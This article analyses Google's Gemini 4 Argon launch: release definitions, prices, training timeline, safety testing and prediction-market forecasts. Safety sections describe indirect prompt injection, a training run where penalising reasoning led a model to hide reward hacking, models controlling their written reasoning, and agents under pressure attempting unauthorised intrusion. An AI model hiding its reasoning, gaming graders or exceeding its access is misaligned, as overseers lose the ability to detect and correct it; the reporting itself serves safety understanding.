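Horsey wrote in July that people were already testing Gemini 4, so by an August launch he must have meant more than testing. Google missed the end of August by 30 days if a launch means announcing the model by name or giving selected users access, which happened on the same day. It missed by 43 days if a launch means general availability.

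A stricter definition of a release might require that people can try the model without paying. Among the API changelog's entries for the four main models, the first to mention a free tier is the one for Hydrogen on 12 November, 73 days after the end of August.

Private access could have begun earlier. Google's own researchers had an early version of Argon for the Cogentic work, and partners may have had one before 30 September. But if private access counted as a launch, then Gemini 3.5 Pro had launched too, and much of the summer's news about Google was that the model had not launched.

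Google uses the term "general availability" loosely. Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS, which turns text into speech, became generally available through the Gemini API on 22 September. The release notes for Google Cloud, a separate service that sells the same model, list it as a preview on 28 September and as generally available only on 26 October. The two services give the same date for Argon, but a bet on the release of another Gemini model could easily lead to a dispute.

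A model can be "generally available" and still be closed to most people. On 13 October Google also made Gemini 4 Argon Cyber Permissive, a version for defensive security work, generally available, but only to organisations on the Fairwind Program's list of approved users. The term there seems to mean that the product is finished and supported.

A model can count as released without ever becoming generally available. Google launched Gemini 3 Pro as a preview on 18 November 2025, and customers used it for almost four months before Google shut it down on 9 March 2026 and redirected requests to the preview of 3.1 Pro. The API changelog never lists 3 Pro as generally available.

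The definition can also affect when the public gets safety information, because a company that counts only full availability as the release can put off its fullest account of a model that people already use. In April 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro was in use but had no model card, the document in which Google describes a model and its testing. Google told Fortune that a report was "forthcoming". Fortune later reported that Google had published a six-page card and said a fuller technical report would follow when the final version became fully available. The *Gemini 2.5* report is dated 17 June, about eleven weeks after Google's first statement. The delay with Argon was much shorter. Google published its safety post 13 days after the selected defenders got access.

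### Who could use Argon, and what it cost

*Gemini 4 Argon on Vertex AI* (Aleinikov, 2026) described Argon on 2 October as in a "gated preview", priced at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Aleinikov, a cloud engineer, was advising companies on what to prepare before Google opened the model more widely. So Google had published the price before most customers could use the model. Artificial Analysis had also scored the model by then, but had no speed figure for it.

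The title of Google's 13 October page describes Argon as "now available for everyone", but some access required a subscription. Developers could use it through the API, and companies through Google's cloud platform. Among consumers, it went to Google AI Pro and Ultra subscribers, according to Radar Digital's *Google releases Gemini 4 Argon and announces API price increase* (2026). In Antigravity, Google's coding tool, only Ultra subscribers got it.

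The API price was an introductory offer, and the standard price doubled to $4 and $20 on 1 December. A job with 100,000 input tokens and 20,000 output tokens cost $0.40 in November and costs $0.80 now. ModelIndex.ai also lists a "flex" rate of half the introductory price, $1 and $5, and a rate 10% above the introductory price, $2.20 and $11, for the United States version of the cloud service.

Long answers can cost much more than that. Argon's limit is 1,048,576 tokens for input and output together, and its hidden reasoning counts as output. An answer that used nearly all of this would cost about $10 at the introductory price and $21 at the standard one. Argon writes at most 65,536 tokens at a time, so a program has to ask it to continue, up to sixteen times in all, to get an answer that long. At launch, this worked through only one of the two main ways of calling the model. Google added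 support for the other on 5 November, more than three weeks into general availability.

Google deprecated Argon on 1 December, advising customers to move to another model. From 15 December, Google will send requests for Argon to Carbon and charge Carbon's rates. Argon will have been generally available for 63 days, 49 of them at the introductory price.

### How the Gemini 4 models are related

Google dropped its Pro and Flash labels for these models and named them after chemical elements, so the names don't show which one is bigger or better. Prices are a better guide:

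| Model | Standard price per million tokens read / written | Notes |
|---|---|---|
| Argon | $4 / $20 | Half price until 30 November. Carbon replaces it on 15 December |
| Carbon | $4 / $20 | Half price until 30 November |
| Neon | $3 / $15 | Paid customers only |
| Hydrogen | $1.50 / $7.50 | Also has a free tier |

Carbon is Argon's successor. The two have the same prices and usage limits, and programs written for Argon work with Carbon unchanged. Google warns that Carbon can use more thinking tokens on complex tasks, so the bill may still rise.

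Hydrogen takes over Flash's role. It costs the same as Gemini 3.6 Flash did in July, and Google's migration instructions are for developers moving from 3.8 Flash. Neon is meant to sit between Hydrogen and Carbon. Releasebot's *Gemini Updates & Release Notes* briefly associates Carbon with advanced reasoning, Hydrogen with fast coding and Neon with flexible performance, in the site's words rather than Google's. The models' order by price isn't quite their order by quality, since Neon at its highest setting scored one point higher than Carbon on the Artificial Analysis index.

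Google also has versions of Argon, Carbon and Neon for approved cyber defenders. It released the Argon and Carbon versions on the same days as the ordinary models, and the Neon version on 23 November, five days after the ordinary one.

The release notes describe how Google sells these models, not how it made them. Hydrogen and Neon may have been distilled from a larger Gemini 4 model, which is how Google has trained smaller models before. Carbon may be Argon's base model with more post-training, or it may have a different base model. Their identical prices and usage limits suggest that they cost about the same to run, which would fit a shared base.

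Their speeds fit it less well. ModelIndex.ai measured Argon at 105 tokens per second on Google's cloud, while Artificial Analysis measured Carbon at 57. But the firms measured them weeks apart, and a model slows down when more people use it, so the difference could have nothing to do with size.

### The 84 days from July to October

Google made Argon generally available 84 days after announcing that pre-training had started, which is fast for a new base model. Google took 93 days to get from Gemini 3 Pro to 3.1 Pro, an update within the same generation.

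The schedule was even tighter than 84 days, because Argon was ready for its first outside users after 71. If Google needed four to six weeks after pre-training for post-training, evaluation and preparation for serving, which would already be quick, then pre-training must have finished between 19 August and 2 September. If it had begun on 21 July, it would have lasted only 29 to 43 days.

Computing power alone doesn't rule this out. The invented model with 3 trillion parameters, 5% of them active, needed 2.7 × 10^25 operations to train. One 8,960-chip pod of the kind Google used for Gemini 2.5 performs about 4.3 × 10^24 operations in 30 days at 40% of its maximum speed. Six or seven pods could therefore train the model in that time, and Google now has faster chips. But the invented model with 8 trillion parameters would take about 100 of those pods, or some 900,000 chips.

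Still, the run probably began well before Google announced it. On 22 July, a day after the announcement, Pichai told analysts that he was excited by the progress he was seeing internally on Gemini 4, and a run that was one day old would have given him no progress to see. Google's researchers also reportedly used an early version of Argon for the Cogentic paper, which suggests an earlier start too. After the embarrassment over Gemini 3.5 Pro, Google had good reason to wait until a new run was going well before telling investors about it.

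Alternatively, Argon may have been an improved candidate for 3.5 Pro that Google sold under the new name, and the run announced in July may have produced Carbon instead. This would explain why Argon arrived so quickly, why 3.5 Pro never did, and why Google replaced Argon after only two months. Google would then have had 112 days between the July statement and Carbon's general availability, which is still fast but easier to believe.

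Argon's results count against this idea. It scored far above Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same version of the Artificial Analysis index, though Google had supposedly struggled to push the model past Flash. Its standard price also suggests a much bigger model than Flash. And Google had just told investors that the next generation required a larger base model, so presenting a leftover from the previous generation to them as the new one would have been risky. None of this is conclusive, because post-training can produce large gains and prices don't always follow model size.

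The available evidence doesn't settle when the run began or whether Argon came from it. Google's model cards for Gemini 3 Pro and 3.6 Flash state whether each model builds on an earlier one. A similar statement about Argon would show whether it was a fresh base model, but not when its training started. Google DeepMind's safety report on Argon has about a page on model training, but that page is in a chapter on safety measures and is unlikely to give the dates of a pre-training run.

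The simplest explanation is that Argon came from the run announced in July, which was already weeks or months old by then. In that case, an internal target of August, at least for a limited release, would have been more plausible than it looked from Google's public statements. There is no evidence that Google had such a target.

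## The safety work that came before release

Google had to test Argon for severe risks before the public could use it. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) contains the rules for those tests and covers the company's most capable models. Google published version 3.1 on 17 April, three months before it first mentioned Gemini 4. In October, Google DeepMind reported on Argon's safety in more than 90 pages, organised around the same risks.

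### What Google's rules require

Three of the framework's four risk areas cover people misusing a model to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or manipulate people on a large scale. The fourth covers AI research and misalignment. A misaligned model pursues goals its developers did not intend, and a model that greatly speeds up AI research could leave society less able to manage all the other risks.

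Google has set critical capability levels in each area. A model that reaches one could contribute to severe harm if it had no safeguards. There are five:

| Critical capability level | What a model at this level does | Recommended security level |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN uplift 1 | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Cyber uplift 1 | Helps enough with high-impact cyberattacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
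| Harmful manipulation 1 (exploratory) | Changes beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, systematically enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| AI research acceleration 1 | Has already made AI progress substantially faster than it was historically | 3 |
| AI research automation 1 | Can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | 4 |

The security levels follow a scale from the research organisation RAND that measures how well a company protects a model's parameters from theft. Anyone who copies the parameters can train the refusals out of the model, so safeguards on the public service offer little protection after a theft.

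Version 3.1 also introduced two lower "tracked" levels for harm that is significant but not severe, one for CBRN and the other for stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches the latter if it knows enough about where it is running, and is good enough at evading basic oversight, that Google can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control.

Google tests each new frontier model against these levels before first releasing it outside the company. Testers try to get the model's best performance by giving it the tools and computing time that a determined attacker might. Google also sets alert thresholds, which are meant to give warning before a model reaches a critical level, because the model may improve between full assessments. Crossing an alert threshold leads to closer analysis and a response plan, but doesn't block a release.

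If the model has reached a critical level, Google develops safeguards, tests whether people can get round them, and writes a safety case, which is an evidence-based argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal review body has to agree before the release. For the three misuse areas, this process applies only to external releases, so staff can keep using and developing the model in the meantime. For the AI research levels, it also applies to high-risk uses inside the company.

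Much depends on the word "acceptable", which has no numerical definition. Google acknowledges that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis". It may also consider whether another company's public model has the same dangerous ability and weaker safeguards, in which case releasing its own model would add little risk. This reasoning makes sense for a single release, but if every company follows it, the least careful one sets the standard for the rest.

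Google can do less than a full assessment in two other cases. It may skip one for a low-risk release, such as giving a model to a few trusted testers, if the review body accepts the risk. It also has to reassess a later version only if the model has become meaningfully more capable and Google believes the improvement could undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk. Carbon seems to meet at least the first condition, since it clearly beat Argon on the ExploitGym cybersecurity test.

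The framework doesn't name the body that makes these decisions, but everyone with a formal say works for the company that wants to sell the model. According to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* page, its Responsibility and Safety Council is chaired by Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, the vice president for responsibility. The council reviews research and projects, so it was presumably involved with Argon.

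### What Google tested in Argon

Google assessed Argon's CBRN risk against both the critical and the tracked level, and brought in outside testers. It also checked whether the model could recognise that it was being tested and was deliberately doing badly, because a low score on a weapons test would then make it look safer than it is.

The cyber assessment probably had the most influence on the release plan. According to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, that earlier model had already crossed Google's alert threshold for cyberattacks, but not the critical one. Argon is much stronger and scored 83.4% on SEC-bench Pro, another cybersecurity test, just behind GPT-6 Astra's 85.4%, so it very likely crossed the alert threshold too. But benchmark scores can't establish whether it reached the critical level, because that depends on how much harm people could do with its help.

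Google tested Argon's safeguards against both cyber and CBRN misuse in two ways. Coverage tests measure how often a safeguard catches the requests it should. Robustness tests measure how well it resists jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model into answering anyway. A safeguard can do well on coverage and badly on robustness if it recognises a plainly worded request but misses the same request disguised as fiction.

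Google wrote about 15 pages on harmful manipulation, compared with 7 on cyberattacks. The subject may need more explanation because it is unsettled, and Google describes its own critical level for manipulation as exploratory. It is fairly easy to tell whether a program has broken into a computer, but much harder to show that a conversation changed what someone believes and that the change would last outside a test.

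Google DeepMind found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" in AI research, which puts Argon below the framework's acceleration level. It also found that AI was automating some parts of the work while people remained involved, which puts Argon below full automation. Google allows itself to rely on data about its own progress because it reasons that nobody else is likely to try much harder to automate AI research. That reasoning is fair, but outsiders can't check the data.

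Google also looked for misalignment, including cheating on tasks and going beyond what a user asked for. Dragan and Popa reported that Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit that behavior.

### Why cyber defenders got Argon first

A model that can find a security flaw in a program can help the program's owner fix it or help a criminal exploit it, and the request may look the same either way. Refusals are therefore a crude safeguard here, because refusing every suspicious request would make the model useless to the people who protect hospitals and banks, while answering every request would help their attackers.

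Google's Fairwind Program gets around this problem by checking the user instead of the request. Cyber defenders apply to join, and approved ones get capabilities that Google keeps from the general public. The framework also lists user verification among its safeguards for dangerous capabilities. The approach depends on how well Google vets applicants and how well approved users secure their accounts, since an attacker with a stolen login would have the same access.

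Argon's defenders had a 13-day head start. That is enough time to find many flaws and fix some, but probably not enough for every organisation using the affected software to install the fixes.

The defenders' access on 30 September may have fallen under the framework's exception for trusted testers. If so, Google had until Argon's wider release to finish its full assessment. Schenck similarly wrote that day that access would expand once Google was convinced the model was robust enough.

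### The safeguards Google wanted before wider access

Google DeepMind's *Gemini* page lists four areas of work under the heading "Strengthening frontier safeguards before broad availability".

The most familiar safety goal is for a model to refuse harmful requests. Google wanted Argon to do this without also refusing legitimate research, such as a biologist's question about how a virus spreads. A test made up only of harmful requests won't show whether a model refuses too much, so testers also need harmless questions that sound dangerous.

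Another area of safety work is resistance to indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or document that the model will read while working for somebody else. For example, a user might ask an agent to summarise the day's emails, and one of them might contain a line telling the agent to forward the user's passwords. The agent receives the user's request and the attacker's line as the same kind of text, so it has to work out which to follow. Google calls Argon its "most resilient model yet" against these attacks, which compares it with earlier Gemini models but doesn't give the rate at which attacks still succeed. Cutting that rate from 20% to 5% would be an achievement, but an attacker who can send a hundred emails would probably still get through.

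Google also monitors Argon for misaligned behaviour, using a system that tracks the model's chain of thought (its written reasoning) and its actions, and stops the model when necessary. Actions alone are often ambiguous or reveal a problem too late. For example, the model may delete a file as part of its job or to hide a mistake, and its reasoning can show which.

The last area is sealing sandboxes, the isolated computer environments in which Google trains and tests models. An agent in a sandbox can run programs and make mistakes without affecting anything outside. If the sandbox has a forgotten connection to the internet, a model learning to attack a practice target could reach a real one. Google says it isolates and seals these environments before high-risk training or tests begin.

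The wording suggests that some of this work was unfinished. Google writes that it is "deploying" the monitoring and "hardening" the sandboxes, on the same page where it says subscribers can use Argon today. The present tense may only reflect that security work is continuous, but it leaves unclear how much was in place on 13 October.

### When a penalty reached the model's reasoning

The monitoring works only if the written reasoning reflects what the model is doing, and training can spoil that. Dragan and Popa described a training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking was mistakenly applied to the model's reasoning. Reward hacking is the same kind of cheating on tasks that can inflate benchmark scores.

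Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quoted details from Google's safety report about a small training run that was not part of any production model. Over the course of training, the model's use of words related to hacking fell by 61%, while signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Most of the 61% change in vocabulary may have come from the model saying less about each shortcut, even as it took more of them overall. Suppose that the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, and that the signs in its solutions are a fair measure of the total, so that it took 126 at the end. Silent shortcuts would then have risen from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones would have fallen by only 10%, from 89 to 80.

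The reason is that reinforcement learning makes whatever scores well more likely. If the grader also penalises cheating that it finds in the reasoning, the score for an attempt is roughly

score = task result − penalty for shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning.

Take some invented numbers. An honest attempt at a hard task earns 0.4 on average, a shortcut always earns 1, and the penalty is 0.8. Then:

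| Behaviour | Task result | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Shortcut, discussed in the reasoning | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Shortcut, not mentioned | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With the penalty, honesty gets a higher reward than open cheating, as its designers would hope. But silent cheating gets the highest reward, and the model can learn it without planning any deception. If the model occasionally happens to leave out the words that reveal the cheating, training will reinforce the omission.

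Google compared this with a similar run in which the grader could no longer see the reasoning. In that run, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. The penalty therefore probably caused the change, although two small runs can't show how large the effect would be in a model like Argon.

Google therefore doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. The drawback is that engineers who spot cheating there, often the easiest place to find it, have to fix the task or the grader instead of penalising the reasoning. In return, they can still use the reasoning to detect problems. Argon tried to game its grading in rare cases during training, and an honest chain of thought makes such cases much easier to find.

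The rule may not be enough by itself. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, a research note, tested a penalty that applied only to the final answer of a small open model, Qwen3-4B. The researchers trained the model on text puzzles and took off points each time a certain word appeared in the answer. This can change the reasoning too. The model bases its answer partly on its reasoning, so reasoning that avoids the word tends to lead to answers that avoid it, and training rewards both. Every company penalises harmful answers, so some pressure on the reasoning is hard to avoid.

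A model might also be able to hide its intentions if it had a reason to. Cheng pointed out that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than any current model on a test of how well a model can control what it writes in its reasoning. Nobody knew this when it was released because the test didn't exist yet. A model that can control its reasoning doesn't necessarily use that ability to deceive, but the ability makes a clean-looking chain of thought weaker evidence of its intentions.

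The issue extends beyond Google. Constantin (2026) reported in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that safety researchers thought OpenAI's Astra did less of its reasoning in visible text. In a 2025 paper, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and others had asked developers to report such changes.

### Whether pressure over dates shortened the tests

Google was under pressure after the trouble with Gemini 3.5 Pro. It had missed a date and fallen behind its rivals in the rankings, which gave it an obvious reason to hurry its safety tests.

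Google may also be tempted to save time on the tests. It can evaluate early checkpoints while training continues, but it can't test the finished safeguards until they exist. Outside testers are probably the most likely to lose time, because they have to wait for Google to give them a nearly finished model. If training is delayed and the launch date stays fixed, they have less time to test it.

The framework sets no minimum testing period to prevent this. Competition can even lower the safety standard a model has to meet, because Google may count other companies' less protected models as a reason its own adds little risk. There are likely to be more such models the further Google falls behind its competitors.

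But none of this shows that Google cut Argon's tests short. The August date came from Horsey, and Google had set no public deadline for Gemini 4. It did have one for 3.5 Pro, and it held that model back despite the embarrassment. That is some evidence in Google's favor, although the reported problem was quality, and delaying a model that would disappoint customers is easier than delaying an excellent one over a worrying test result.

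Google's record with Gemini 2.5 Pro is less reassuring, because people were using the model before its model card came out. According to Fortune, critics said that releasing it without a card broke commitments Google had made to the US government in 2023 and at an international summit in 2024. A Google spokesperson called any suggestion of broken commitments "inaccurate". Fortune reported that when the card appeared, Kevin Bankston, an AI governance expert, described its information on safety tests as "meager". Google may have run the tests and written them up later, so the episode is better evidence of hurried publishing than of hurried testing, though outsiders can't distinguish the two.

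Google did much better on this count with Argon. It published a safety post promptly, and its full report was many times longer than the 2025 card. It also opened access in stages. A company in a panic would probably have skipped the 13 days with defenders when new rival models were arriving every week. Deadline pressure is still a good general reason for outside checks, but the only argument that it weakened Argon's tests is that Google had a motive to rush.

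### Outside testers and what they can see

Google DeepMind (2025) named Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode among the outside firms that had tested Gemini 3, and its report on Argon has sections on independent testing for CBRN, cyberattacks and manipulation. Outside testers are useful because they may try things the model's developers wouldn't think of, but they depend on Google for access and time, and often for permission to publish.

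Testing by outsiders continued after the release. IT之家, a Chinese technology news site, reported in November that Argon agents in an experiment by the safety company Trajectory Labs had tried to get into a real organisation's systems without permission. The experimenters had put the agents under pressure, so the experiment doesn't show how often this would happen in ordinary use. But it suggests that Google's tests before release had not removed the problem, and it is a good reason for the monitoring and sealed sandboxes on Google's list.

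*How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, a study of eight public release documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, argues that the evidence that matters most to a release decision can stay inside the company. For Argon, that evidence would include any disagreements among the reviewers, the results that led Google to change its plans, and any tests it dropped for lack of time. A longer safety report makes Google's reasoning easier to question, but Google still chooses what to include.

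## How well the forecasts of the date did

Horsey predicted that Gemini 4 would come out in August, which was too early. The cautious forecasts were mostly too late, in one case by eight months. Bettors on the website Polymarket seem to have come closest to 13 October, when Google made Argon generally available.

### The forecasts of that summer

On 26 July, three days before the Geeky Gadgets article, 9to5Google used past release dates to forecast a launch in November or December. It didn't explain its calculation, but Google had been introducing a new generation about once a year. Gemini 1.0 came on 6 December 2023, Gemini 2.0 on 11 December 2024 and Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025, with gaps of 371 and 342 days. Another full year would have put Gemini 4 in mid-November 2026, and another 342 days would have put it on 26 October, but the actual gap was 329 days.

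The forecast missed by 19 days, counting from 1 November. That is good for a method that uses no information about the model, and false rumours could not have affected it. But the site extrapolated from only two gaps and could easily have been wrong by months.

Goldman Sachs reportedly expected Gemini 4 in late 2026 or early 2027. The bank made this forecast after Hassabis became DeepMind's chair and Kavukcuoglu took over Gemini in early August. MindStudio's *Gemini 4 Release Date*, a blog post by a company that sells software for building AI apps, adds that several senior researchers had left for OpenAI and Anthropic. One was Noam Shazeer, who worked on the 2017 mixture-of-experts paper. The post contains factual errors (it predicts Gemini 4 for "late 2025" and says that Gemini 3.5 Pro had shipped), so its account of the departures may also be unreliable.

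A change like that is a sensible reason to expect delay, because a new head may reopen old decisions and people who leave take a lot of knowledge about the training with them. But Gemini 4 was already in pre-training by then, so it was late for anyone to change the base model. MindStudio reports that Hassabis had been less committed than rival laboratories to the race in coding and agents, where Pichai wanted Google to improve. If so, his stepping back may even have helped by reducing disagreement within the company. Google released Argon about two months later, at the very beginning of what could be called late 2026, so most of the bank's window was too late.

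The worst forecast came from FutureSearch, an AI forecasting company. Its *When will Google ship the flagship version of Gemini 4* put the median release date at 15 June 2027 and gave only a 10% chance of a release by 15 March 2027. Argon came out 153 days before the March date and 245 days before the median. The forecast was also too late if the flagship is taken to be Carbon, the better model, whose general release in November came four months before the 10% date.

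FutureSearch treated 21 July as the day pre-training started. The run had probably begun well before then, which would explain much of the error. The forecast also included a 15% chance that organisational delays would push the release past the end of 2027.

Polymarket had separate contracts for different deadlines. MindStudio gave their prices as a 68% chance of release by 31 October and 85% by 30 November. Another vendor's page listed 13 August prices of 2% for release by the end of August and 23% by the end of September. These prices imply a 21% chance of release in September, 45% in October, 17% in November and 15% later or never. Spreading the October share evenly over the month puts the median release date around 19 October, six days after the actual release. That date is a rough estimate because the two pairs of prices may come from different days, but October clearly has the largest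 share.

| Forecast | When made | Predicted release | Compared with 13 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9to5Google | 26 July | November or December | At least 19 days too late |
| Geeky Gadgets | 29 July | August | At least 43 days too early |
| Goldman Sachs | After the leadership change | Late 2026 or early 2027 | Mostly too late |
| FutureSearch | After 21 July | Median of 15 June 2027 | 245 days too late |
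| Polymarket | Around mid-August | Median of about 19 October | About 6 days too late |

By 24 August, Horsey had stopped naming a month and wrote only that analysts thought the release "could occur very soon". The page's browser title includes "Release Date Predictions", but the only prediction on it that could be proved wrong is the July headline about an August launch, which is still linked as further reading. The next useful information came on 23 September, when The Information reported Kavukcuoglu's remark that the release was near. He was right, but his remark gave little warning because Google announced Argon only a week later.

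### How bets become a probability

A Polymarket contract is a question with a deadline, such as whether Google will release Gemini 4 by 31 August. A "Yes" share pays one dollar if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If a trader believes the chance is q and a share costs p dollars, the expected profit from buying one is

q × 1 − p = q − p.

Traders can expect to profit by buying if they think the event is more likely than the price implies, or by selling if they think it is less likely. Their trades move the price until few people expect to profit from doing either. The price is then roughly an average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by how much money they are willing to risk. For example, Polymarket's *Gemini 4.0 released by June 30, 2026?* displays a price of nine cents as a "9% chance".

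This works well only if enough people trade. The June contract had attracted $52,867 in bets, but the August one had attracted only $565 by 3 August, according to Orrery's *Gemini 4.0 released by August 31, 2026?*, a page that republishes Polymarket's data. The price that morning was 14%, down from 41% a day earlier. Traders had bet $521 of the $565 in the last 24 hours, so the 41% was based on about $45 of trades and was weak evidence that they took the August rumour seriously. A new contract that nobody has traded usually starts near 50%, and most of the drop was probably the first few traders correcting that.

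Even the 14% was imprecise, because the best offers to buy and sell were 17 cents apart. If 14 cents was the midpoint, a buyer had to pay about 22.5 cents and a seller got about 5.5 cents. A trader who put the chance anywhere between about 5.5% and 22.5% would have expected to lose money by either buying or selling, so the price was compatible with any estimate in that range. By 6 August the price had reportedly fallen to 6%, and a week later to 2%. It fell partly because the month was running out and Google had announced nothing.

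The September contract reportedly fell too, from 43% on 6 August to 23% on 13 August. The news of DeepMind's new leadership had just come out, and traders may have reasoned as Goldman Sachs did. But there was so little money in these contracts that a single trader could also have moved the price that far.

Hundreds of employees and partners may know the planned date of an AI release, and any of them could bet on it from an anonymous account. Polymarket has faced suspicions of insider trading on other subjects. Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket Iran Bets Draw Fresh Dispute and Insider Scrutiny* (2026) described newly created accounts that made hundreds of thousands of dollars from well-timed bets on a ceasefire between the United States and Iran. Insider trading cheats the people on the other side of the bet, but it makes the price more accurate. It can also leak information the company had not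 approved for release to anyone watching the price.

An insider had little to gain from the August contract. Orders worth only $581 were open on 3 August, and someone who knew that Google would not release Gemini 4 that month could have earned about five cents on each share. Insiders have more to gain from bigger releases. Miller (2026), in *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.5*, reported $342,392 of trading within 24 hours on the contracts for that model.

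### What Polymarket counted as a release

Google announced Argon on 30 September, the last day of Polymarket's September contract, and gave it to selected cyber defenders. Under Polymarket's rules, the contract should still have settled as "No". The August contract, as Orrery reproduces it, required a model that the public could use and ruled out "a closed beta or any form of private access". The June contract had the same conditions, so the September one almost certainly did too. Google also had to announce that the model was open to the general public, but in its post that day it said only that Argon was "rolling out soon".

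The rules also accept "open rolling waitlist signups". It is a stretch to call the Fairwind Program an open waitlist, because Google vets the applicants. But cyber defenders could apply to it, so a trader who had bought "Yes" could still have argued that it qualified.

A bigger problem is that the rules are inconsistent about which product counts. Their first sentence specifies "Google's Gemini 4.0 Flash model", but a later one allows any product named Gemini 4.0 or recognised as the successor to Gemini 3. Google stopped using the Flash label with this generation. Argon met the broader condition on 13 October, which would resolve the October contract to "Yes". If only a Flash model counts, the contract would resolve to "No", because the earliest candidate is Hydrogen, which took over Flash's role on 12 November, and arguably no model has qualified yet. The rules also list "Gemini 3.0 Flash"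 among the products that don't count, so somebody probably adapted them from an older contract and left "Flash" in by accident.

Polymarket leaves such questions to a system called UMA. Someone proposes an outcome and puts down a deposit, and the outcome stands if nobody challenges it in time. If someone challenges it, holders of UMA's digital tokens vote. Bloomberg Law's *Millions on Polymarket Decided by Anonymous Crypto Holders* (2025) described the voters as anonymous crypto traders arguing in an online chatroom, and reported a growing backlash from users.

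The price of a badly worded contract combines two forecasts, one about the company and the other about the voters. Suppose a trader was 90% sure that Google would release some Gemini 4 model by the end of October, and 80% sure that the voters would accept one without "Flash" in its name. To that trader, a "Yes" share was worth 0.9 × 0.8, or 72 cents. Reading that price as the chance of a release would understate the trader's estimate by 18 percentage points.

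### Scoring the forecasts

The Brier score is a simple way to grade a forecast given as a probability. It is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome,

score = (p − o)²,

where p is the forecast and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, a confident and completely wrong one scores 1, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

Google released no Gemini 4 model in August, so each forecast's Brier score is the square of the probability it gave to an August launch. The market price of 2% scores 0.0004, and the 14% price on 3 August scores about 0.02. A reader who gave the rumour an 80% chance would score 0.64.

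The score for a 23% forecast for September depends on how the contract defines a release. If release means general availability, the event didn't happen, and the forecast scores 0.053. If the announcement and the defenders' access count, the event did happen, and the same forecast scores (0.23 − 1)², or 0.593.

The squaring makes it pay to be honest. If a forecaster believes the chance is q but reports p, the score they should expect is

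q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p².

The slope of this expression with respect to p is 2(p − q), which is zero only at p = q, so forecasters expect the best (lowest) score when they report the probability they believe. Someone who believes 30% and reports it expects a score of 0.21. Rounding the forecast down to 0% raises the expected score to 0.30.

A single score can still mislead. FutureSearch gave August almost no chance and so did superbly on that month, although its overall forecast was the worst of the group. Scoring each forecast at four deadlines and taking the average is fairer. That requires some invented numbers, because only Polymarket's traders produced a probability for each deadline. In this table, the believer in the rumour starts at 80% and grows more confident with each later deadline, the "November or December" forecast is split evenly between the two months, and FutureSearch's forecast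 is set at 1% throughout:

| Forecast | By 31 August | By 30 September | By 31 October | By 30 November | Average score if released 13 October | Average score if released 30 September |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | 2% | 23% | 68% | 85% | 0.045 | 0.180 |
| Believer in the August rumour | 80% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 0.363 | 0.163 |
| November or December | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0.313 | 0.563 |
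| FutureSearch | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0.490 | 0.735 |

With 13 October as the release date, Polymarket's prices score best by a wide margin. The long-range forecast scores worse than the rumour, even though the rumour was less careful. Both were badly wrong about two deadlines, but the long-range forecast was more confident about the two it missed. With 30 September as the date, a believer in the rumour scores slightly better than the market. The market would have scored better than the believer with its prices from a week earlier, 6% for August and 43% for September, which give an average score of 0.113.

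The row for November or December overstates the certainty of 9to5Google, which wrote that Gemini 4 "should" launch in those months and never ruled out October. If the site had given a 20% chance of a launch in October and a 60% chance of one by the end of November, its average for the first definition would have improved from 0.313 to 0.20.

### How earlier dates held up

A reader in July could have judged the rumour by how often such dates turn out right. The cases here are Google's two previous flagship projects, Gemini 3 and Gemini 3.5 Pro, and GPT-5.5, which Horsey named as Gemini 4's rival. These are the obvious comparisons, but not a random sample of AI releases.

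Google's own forecast for Gemini 3 was correct. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 set for 2025 launch as Google CEO Pichai manages expectations* reported that Pichai had told investors the model would come out in 2025. Google released it on 18 November. *Google releases its heavily hyped Gemini 3 AI in a sweeping rollout* (Goldman, 2025) described weeks of hype and winking emojis on social media beforehand. The model card for the Pro version leaked early on the morning of the release. The leak was genuine, but it gave anyone planning around the date only a few hours' notice.

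For Gemini 3.5 Pro, Google's own date of June and Geeky Gadgets' date of 17 July were both wrong.

Polymarket's traders did badly on that model too. Orrery's *Will the next Google Gemini Pro model be released by June 26* shows a price of 68% at one point, for a score of 0.46. Orrery's *Will the next Google Gemini Pro model be released by June 19* shows that the contract for a week earlier closed at "No". The traders had presumably believed Google's announcement, which was reasonable. The company's forecast and the market's therefore failed for the same reason and should hardly count as separate misses.

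Two other contracts had a deadline of 31 July. Orrery's *Will a new Gemini flagship be released by July 31, 2026?* shows a price of 61%, with only $32 of open orders and no trades in the previous day. Orrery's *Gemini 3.5 released by July 31?* shows 94%. The prices may come from different weeks, but the questions also differ. Google had released Gemini 3.5 Flash in May, and a trader could expect that to satisfy the second contract, whereas a new flagship had to be something bigger. Google did not release such a flagship by the deadline.

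The forecast for GPT-5.5 did well. OpenAI released the model on 23 April, more than two months before the 30 June deadline of a contract that had stood at about 95%, according to Miller. That forecast scores 0.0025, but the question was easier than most because the deadline was so generous.

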